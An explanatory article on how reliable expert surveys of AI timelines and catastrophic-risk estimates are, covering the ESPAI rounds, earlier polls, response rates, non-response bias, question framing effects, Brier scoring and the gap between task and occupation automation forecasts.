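# The reliability of expert surveys on AI timelines and risks

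## The surveys and what it means for them to be reliable

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence, AI researchers estimate when machines will match or surpass people at most or all kinds of work, and how likely the outcome is to be very good or very bad for humanity. The answers usually reach the public as single figures, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 or a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. Policy analysts also use these figures. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites the 2047 figure alongside prediction markets and models of computing power as evidence on when such systems will arrive.

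That figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the largest and longest-running series of its kind. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, though people were asking experts for AI forecasts long before then.

### From Michie's poll to ESPAI

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that most answered fifty years or more. Little detail survives. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints five figures from Michie's graph as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may well be head counts, with 18 people answering twenty years or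 less, 19 answering fifty years, and 25 answering more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Few people repeated the exercise before 2006. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count eleven more surveys between 2006 and 2019, only four of which appeared in academic outlets. In one of those four, from 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave a paper form to 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The respondents had chosen to attend a meeting about building such machines, so they are not a reliable cross-section of the field.

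In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered, and their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, as the questionnaire defined it, was 2040. Response rates ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the AGI participants, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The AGI group's median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups lay between 2048 and 2050. The overall median therefore largely reflects the views of the group most likely to reply.

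ESPAI invites a whole population of published researchers rather than hand-picked groups like these. The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), invited the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 and 2023 rounds, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), kept nearly the same questions, and the 2023 round extended the invitation to six publication venues. AI Impacts reported the fourth round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

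| Survey | Answers | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Computers with adult human intelligence | Most said 50 years or more |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Passing a Turing test (posing as a human in conversation) | 2040 |
| | | Passing a third-grade school exam | 2030 |
| | | Doing Nobel-level research | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
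| ESPAI 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI; FAOL | "Sooner than we thought" |

In the last column, only the ESPAI rows can be compared to see, at most roughly, how the profession's opinion has changed, because the rows above them differ in both the people surveyed and the event they were asked about.

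### The events and the question

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid phrases that respondents would associate with a particular camp, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity". They defined it as a machine that could do most jobs that people do "at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was.

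The ESPAI surveys kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but defined it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The older definition only required machines to perform most professions as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that this easier definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The change in definition alone may explain the shift from 2040 to 2061.

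Three further instructions narrow the meaning of HLMI. Respondents must ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a jury member. They must consider "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist even if law or custom kept people in every job. They must also assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The 2047 date is therefore conditional on this assumption, and a researcher who fears that a war will halt progress cannot give a later date for that reason.

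The surveys also ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations rather than the tasks used to define HLMI. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimate when this will be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable and estimate a date for it too.

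The instruction about feasibility also applies to FAOL, though readers easily miss this. In a text drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the instruction rules out that requirement. If professional analysts can misread the definition, some respondents who spend 15 minutes on the survey probably do too.

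AI Impacts puts every timing question in one of two forms, and each respondent meets only one form throughout the survey. Reconstructed from the published definitions, the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI looks roughly like this:

> Suppose that human science carries on with no major setback. Say that we have high-level machine intelligence once machines, without help, do all tasks better than human workers and at lower cost. Leave aside anything where being human is the whole point, such as serving on a jury. Consider what is possible, whether or not anyone adopts it.
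>
> In how many years from now would you put the chance of this at:
>
> 10%? ____ years
>
> 50%? ____ years
>
> 90%? ____ years

In the fixed-years form, respondents are instead given three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fill in a probability for each. In either form, a person's answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigns each person only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, so neither widely cited date is based on all 2,778 respondents.

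### Three things that "reliable" can mean

People who call a survey reliable usually mean that they can trust it. Specialists in measurement use the word more narrowly, to mean that the same instrument gives the same answer when it is used again. Validity is whether the instrument measures what its makers say it measures, which for these surveys would be what practitioners know about the future of their field. Accuracy is whether the answers come true.

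In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the method, Grace defends the survey at length as a record of what researchers think, citing its size, its vague invitations and its rehearsals, in which test respondents thought aloud while answering. She also writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". This does not contradict her defence, because her doubt is about whether researchers' opinions are a good guide to the future.

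Checking reliability in the narrow sense requires constant wording. ESPAI has kept its wording constant, apart from small edits and added questions. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of its data as not directly comparable. The ESPAI date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared between those last two rounds, and people should change their answers when they have new evidence, so the thirteen-year shift does not prove that the survey is unreliable. In a fast-moving field, it is hard to tell whether the results of a repeat survey changed because the survey is unreliable or because opinions changed.

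Comparisons within a single round avoid this difficulty. In 2023, respondents from the four added venues had similar views to those from NeurIPS and ICML, which is a good sign for repeatability. Answers to the two forms of the timing question differed far more. One form gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the other in 34. Similar framing effects appear in all the ESPAI rounds.

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the clearest example of survey results that repeat but are inconsistent with each other. The date for FAOL was 75 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, or very nearly, and the two dates should be close together. Respondents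 were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the two groups should also hold much the same beliefs on average. At least one of the dates must therefore reflect something other than a belief about when machines will be able to do all human work. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. Respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply, but then they are answering a different question from the one that the headlines report.

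Repeatable answers can also be wrong. Müller and Bostrom mention an old observation that predictions of human-level AI cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made. A survey that gave this answer in 1975, 2000 and 2025 would be consistent, but it would have predicted arrival in 2000, 2025 and 2050, and at most one of those dates can be right.

A valid survey can also be inaccurate, because it may faithfully record opinions that turn out to be mistaken. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with top records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) but still expected too little progress, so even a flawless poll of those experts would have reproduced their error.

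How much validity a survey needs depends on its purpose. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" It treated the replies as a picture of how researchers perceive risk and did not claim that they were predictive. Sincere answers are enough for that purpose. Grace similarly argues that part of ESPAI can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if every probability in the survey is a poor forecast. Planning around the 2047 date requires more than sincerity, because the researchers must know something about the future and the questionnaire must draw that knowledge out.

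### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast of "50% by 2047" is compatible with either outcome, so probabilities can only be tested across many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on each forecast. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a researcher gives three events probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, and the first two happen:

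- 80%, happened: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- 50%, happened: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25
- 10%, did not happen: (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01

The score is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.10. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the researcher has done better than that. If the third event had also happened, its term would have been (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the score about 0.37, much worse than 0.25, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

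Calibration alone is a weak test because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives an 80% chance to five events, of which four happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, of which one happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.16 because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

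Both measures need resolved forecasts, and the headline questions have produced hardly any. The 2016 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. It had not arrived when that period ended in 2025, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. But a forecast of 1% would have scored even better, and one of 30% would have scored only 0.09, so a single result of this kind is weak evidence of insight rather than luck. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

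Shorter-range questions are a way around this problem. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that their respondents expected 20 of 32 narrower milestones within ten years, which would eventually allow a check on the experts' accuracy. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four questions to their survey purely to test forecasting skill. One was whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Another, included at one of their two locations, was whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Four questions per person are too few to establish anyone's calibration. Even a long list of milestones provides less evidence than its length suggests, because one surprise in the general pace of AI can make dozens of forecasts wrong together.

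### Between a researcher's head and a published number

Apart from bad luck, a survey figure can be inaccurate for two reasons. The researchers surveyed may not know the answer, or they may know something useful that gets lost at any of four points before the figure is published.

A survey's reliability depends first on who answers it. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023, and roughly 15% took the survey. The data therefore don't include what the other authors knew, or what people know who build AI systems but don't publish at the six venues.

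Researchers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words in a survey. This may include a sense of which lines of work are close to succeeding. Even thoughts that respondents can express may not fit the survey's answer format. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 54 participants left 119 written comments. Some explained that they had entered an enormous number of years to mean "never", which would not have been clear from the numbers alone.

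The wording of a question affects how respondents turn their beliefs into numbers. The same person may give one answer about "every task" and another about "all occupations", and both may change depending on whether the survey supplies years and asks for probabilities or supplies probabilities and asks for years.

The last step is to aggregate the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must first draw a continuous curve through each person's few points and then merge the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. Even simple averaging involves choices. From the same answers, Müller and Bostrom calculated a median year of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, both excluding the seven people who ticked "never".

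## Who is asked and who answers

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to all of them. One paper at any of these venues was enough to qualify, for doctoral students as well as professors, and nobody assessed their expertise separately.

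According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It shuffled the addresses, offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and offered nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It sent at least four reminders before closing the survey on 24 October. 1,607 messages bounced or failed. At the remaining 18,459 addresses, 2,778 people answered at least one question, for a published response rate of 15%.

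The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients who knew the series or followed the links could guess that the survey would ask about risk.

AI Impacts assigns questions at random, and most of them went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which has misled some readers. For example, only about a quarter of respondents answered the extinction question with a hundred-year limit. The rest received one of two close variants, though they can appear to have skipped the question. Random assignment makes each of these smaller groups a fair sample of the people who replied to the survey, but it doesn't correct for any differences between them and the people who never replied.

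### A larger survey with a lower response

The University College London (UCL) survey of researchers' worries drew on a wider population. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) listed 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv and randomly selected 99,516. They wrote to these people in June 2024, sent two reminders and did not pay them. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team called it the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

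| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Authors in four arXiv categories, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Replies used | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4%) |

The percentages in the table are shares of all addresses, including those that bounced. They explain why two different response rates have been published for the same survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, gives 4%, which counts only the replies left after exclusions, and compares it with the 15% for her own survey, ESPAI. It is fairer to compare finished forms, which gives 13% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

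ESPAI's response rate is also respectable for a survey of its size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that inviting more than 20,000 people should produce a response rate of around 10%. But exceeding that rate doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

### The worst case

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who don't, and its possible size is easy to work out. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Let *q* be the share of people with that view among those who stayed silent. Then, among everyone contacted:

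> share = (0.15 × 0.58) + (0.85 × *q*)

The share is about 9% if no nonrespondents hold the view (*q* = 0) and about 94% if all of them do (*q* = 1). Without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the share could be anywhere in between. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of people did not reply, so a bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

The UCL survey does worse on this test. Less than 4% of the researchers contacted answered its open question about what worries them most. About 3% of the 3,718 replies named existential risk, but the share of everyone contacted who would name it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

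The formula's extreme results are implausible. It is more useful for working out how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a given conclusion. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of disaster. For that share to fall below half of everyone contacted, *q*, the share among nonrespondents, would have to be below 49%, or about nine points lower than among respondents. That is not a big difference. The well-known median of 5% depends on the same margin, because a median can be 5% or more only if at least half of the people give 5% or more. For the share to fall below a quarter, *q* would have to be about 19%, a third of the rate among respondents. So the claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is fairly fragile, while the claim that a large minority do is much harder to overturn.

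### Evidence about the silent 85%

Few respondents quit the survey partway, so its extinction results can't be explained by unworried researchers giving up when they reached those questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. 90% answered even the most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Grace calculates that the median extinction estimate would remain 5% even if the people who dropped out were the least worried ones.

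She also argues that if many people had refused because they expected questions about extinction, more would have quit when they reached those questions. This is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because someone halfway through a 16-minute survey for $50 has more reason to finish than someone deleting an email has to start. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

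Grace and colleagues made a more direct check by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract says most groups responded "at similar rates", which is a generous description of the first three figures.

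Still, these imbalances probably change the results very little. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. If they were 10% of non-respondents and 6.6% of respondents, and their views differed from men's by as much as 20 percentage points, the overall figure would shift by less than one point. The shortage of replies from Asia probably made the headline timelines longer and the risk estimates lower, which counts against critics who think the survey alarmist. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, and their median probability for extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, against 5% for North Americans and Europeans.

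The results by seniority are a little less reassuring. The share of respondents giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome barely changes with citations, and is 59% among authors with 1,000 or more. But it falls with years in the field, to 51% among those with at least ten years and 48% among those with at least twenty. Because the majority is so thin, this decline deserves more attention than it gets in the paper.

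Grace and colleagues found that most demographic traits had no significant association with people's answers about HLMI. Demographic imbalances among respondents may therefore matter little, but a sample that matches the population on gender, region and career stage could still contain too many worried people, or too few. Checking for this would require the opinions of people who didn't respond, and public records don't contain them.

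Grace has also looked at whether the organisers' reputation affects which researchers respond. In 2022 she sent some invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (known for its warnings about advanced AI), and some with no logo. Each version had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and sent small batches one after another. Even equal response rates would not rule out bias, because a logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics would skew the answers without changing the rate.

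Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", so at most about a tenth of the sample were committed AI-safety researchers. Among people who chose "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Campaigners therefore cannot be the reason the median is 5%, because it is the same without them.

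However, this finding supports the survey as a poll but weakens it as a source of considered judgement, because people who can't remember thinking about a topic are not experts on it in any useful sense. It is also unclear how much the respondents who had thought a lot about the topic differ from the rest, because the paper's figures conflict. In one table, 71% of them give extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, while in the next, the median for the same outcome is 5% among those who had thought more. If the two tables describe the same people, one of the tables must be wrong.

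Two people who did not take the survey explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who want her to do more work. She guesses that such invitations therefore favour junior people, which is consistent with the citation figures.

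Refusals directly bias the answers about risk only when they stem from a person's views on AI, as Dietterich's did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both motives are more likely to keep out sceptics than worried researchers. Grace treats 10% as a rough and probably too high estimate of such refusals among non-respondents. If that figure is correct, and if all of these people would have answered below 5% while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share answering 5% or more falls from 58% to 53%. The majority disappears once such refusers exceed about 16% of non-respondents, and twelve replies are too few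 to show whether they do.

Sarma and colleagues worry about a different selection effect, in which surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would make the predicted dates too early, whatever its effect on the risk estimates. Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people far more than $50 to respond and see what difference it makes. If the extra replies resembled the existing ones, that would support the survey much more strongly than any comparison of citations can.

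### The dispute over funding and framing

The critics in Scientific American also object to AI Impacts' funding. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, says some people in AI are uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk.

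Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents. She writes that spending $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feeling obliged to reintroduce it would be "weird". She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that she did not know what all her colleagues believed.

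Her reply is a convincing answer to the charge that the team manipulated the results. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so anybody can repeat the calculations. Funding is more likely to influence which questions a team thinks worth asking, and the critics' case is stronger there. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took the survey and later regretted it, complains that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Dietterich objects that some questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

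The second objection applies to the 58%, which is conditional on that assumption. Not every researcher would accept it. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, without defining the term, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. Anyone quoting the 58% should include the condition. ESPAI's separate extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their median answers are no lower.

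O'Donovan and colleagues go further and argue that asking experts for probabilities at all undermines the survey's value, because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. In their own open question, existential risk came well behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). This is consistent with ESPAI, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The UCL team also has its own outlook, since it concludes that policymakers should work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked the question it cared about. Grace's defence is that there should be "at least one survey" on whether researchers take existential risk seriously, a modest claim that is hard to reject.

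### Conference authors and laboratory staff

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have recorded only the views of people who publish at six venues. Respondents were fairly inexperienced, with a median of five years' work in their area. Mitchell points out that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. This omission matters most for the questions about social harm, which authors at those conferences have studied and most NeurIPS authors have not. For the date of HLMI, the more serious gap is in coverage of staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Some of them publish at the six venues, but people in industry reply less often, and academic papers are a poor way to identify who builds the largest systems.

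O'Donovan and colleagues read their results as support for an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. But 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Companies build the leading AI models, so many of these respondents may themselves be one step away.

Laboratory staff do seem to expect a great deal of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, with US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

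Inside knowledge could explain part of this gap. Laboratory staff can see models before release, and they get more out of the tools they have: 59% said that AI cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, against 26% of adults who use AI at work. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they have a stake in its success. The comparison cannot separate these causes. It also covers only staff and the general public, so it doesn't show how far staff differ from conference authors. Working close to AI development may improve forecasts, since Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while AI experts expected it to be slower than it was.

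Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to a survey than to an interview, because an employee who can't describe an unreleased model can still draw on what they know about it when giving an anonymous forecast. Getting employees to reply is harder. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies take over AI research, secrecy may make researchers harder to reach. ESPAI's industry respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, the same as academics, and slightly higher medians to good outcomes. But "industry" covers far more than the frontier laboratories, so these figures are weak evidence of what people at those laboratories think.

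In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress will become too fast for people to understand or control the systems it produces. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace such work deliberately. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

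The statement is a much worse measure of opinion than ESPAI. The signatories selected themselves, and employees who disagreed had no way to register that. Some may have held back because their names and employers would be public, while others may have signed because their bosses had. The text contains no probabilities or dates, and we can't calculate what percentage signed without knowing how many people had the chance to add their names to the 1,171.

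Commercial motives also make the companies' statements harder to interpret. A warning that AI may soon escape control also advertises how powerful their products are, and rules that slow development could protect the firms already in front. The companies' calls for a slowdown met suspicion at home and abroad. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* covered experts' doubts about the idea and China's description of it as a "Cold War tactic".

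Yet the statement shows more firmly than an anonymous survey could that people inside these companies, not only outsiders, fear losing control of AI. More than a thousand of them signed it by name, including several who direct the research. Finding out what share of insiders agree would require surveying a random sample of staff, and the companies would have to supply the address list.

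## How answers change with wording and over time

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether the survey's date for it is right. Researchers can still check whether people give the same date when the question changes in ways that should make no difference, or when they are asked again a few years later. AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording in every round of ESPAI.

### Years or probabilities

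AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities form of its timing questions. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question by giving years for set probabilities, and 837 by giving probabilities for set years. The set years for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

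Both forms of the question are about the same belief. Respondents give the probability of HLMI by three dates in the fixed-years form, and the dates by which it reaches three probabilities in the fixed-probabilities form. A person with consistent views has, at least implicitly, a probability that HLMI will arrive by each future year, and this probability cannot be lower for a later year. So someone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years must also give at least 50% for 20 years.

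Respondents who were asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who were asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. Respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question, and each group had more than 800 members, so one group having more optimists can't explain the difference. If AI Impacts had used only one form, its estimate of 2047 would have been either 2040 or 2057.

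Some of this gap could come from the analysis. When a person gives 2%, 5% and 15% for the three set years, the analyst has to extend the curve to estimate when the chance will reach 50%. But the gap also appears in raw answers, which involve no curve-fitting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. The groups were small, but the 27 people who supplied years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the 22 who supplied probabilities gave a median chance of 10% for HLMI within 40 years.

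Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample, and in those 289 forecasts the form of the question predicted people's dates more clearly than gender, region, citations or workplace did. They report that the fixed-probabilities form made timelines 57% shorter, but this seems to be a misreading of their own regression. The coefficient of −0.57 applies to the logarithm of the number of years, and *e* to the power −0.57 is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. They also warn that none of the regression's results would survive a correction for the number of tests they ran. Even so, the much larger 2023 sample makes the effect more believable, because it has the same direction and a similar size there.

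Psychologists who study forecasting had noticed this framing effect before ESPAI began. Grace and colleagues cited their work in 2017 and added that there was "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions". Five years later, Zhang and colleagues still listed the cause of the effect and the accuracy of the two framings as questions for future research.

Experiments on stock-market forecasts suggest one possible cause. Participants gave probabilities that were too close to zero whether the question was about a rise or a fall, and the bias was weaker among those who felt confident in their forecasting. AI researchers who feel unsure about HLMI may do the same when they have to supply probabilities, which would make the fixed-years dates too late. But the fixed-probabilities form has its own bias, which would make its dates too early. Asking for the year in which HLMI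 becomes 90% likely suggests that it will become 90% likely, and a doubter has to write "never" or a very large number to disagree. Both explanations predict the gap that ESPAI found, so the gap isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test would be to score each group's forecasts of shorter-range milestones that AI has since reached.

AI Impacts averages over the fixed-probability and fixed-year forms of the question because it has no reason to prefer either. This makes its dates hard to compare with those of surveys that used only one form. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that recent surveys of AI timelines had used fixed probabilities, which tend to give earlier dates. This choice alone may explain some of the difference between those surveys and ESPAI.

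### Every task and every occupation

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is several times larger than the gap between answers to the two forms of the question, and it appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
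| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in some places and 2138 in others, probably because they sometimes round 122 years to 120.)

The definitions, read literally, make the gap even stranger. HLMI requires machines that *can* do every task, whereas FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do every occupation. FAOL is if anything the easier condition, so it should have the earlier date.

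Grace and colleagues point out that the two questions differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question could therefore give later dates because they expect a war or some other disaster. A rough calculation shows how much disaster they would have to expect. If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, then for any year:

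> chance of FAOL = chance that no disruption prevents it × chance of HLMI without disruption

In 2023 respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so assume about 30% by 2037. If the proviso explained the whole gap, respondents would have to see only a one in three chance (0.10/0.30) of avoiding a disaster that derails AI research by 2037, which is a 67% risk. Even if they gave HLMI only a 20% chance by 2037, the risk would have to be 50%. Few can have meant that, so the proviso probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

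The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Just before they estimate when FAOL will happen, respondents have to name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). They then answer the FAOL question with a job in mind that they think is very hard to automate, and they can't consistently predict FAOL before that job is automated. Respondents to the HLMI question aren't asked to think of such a job first. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answer may be the more considered one, because "every task" in the HLMI question includes the hardest tasks too.

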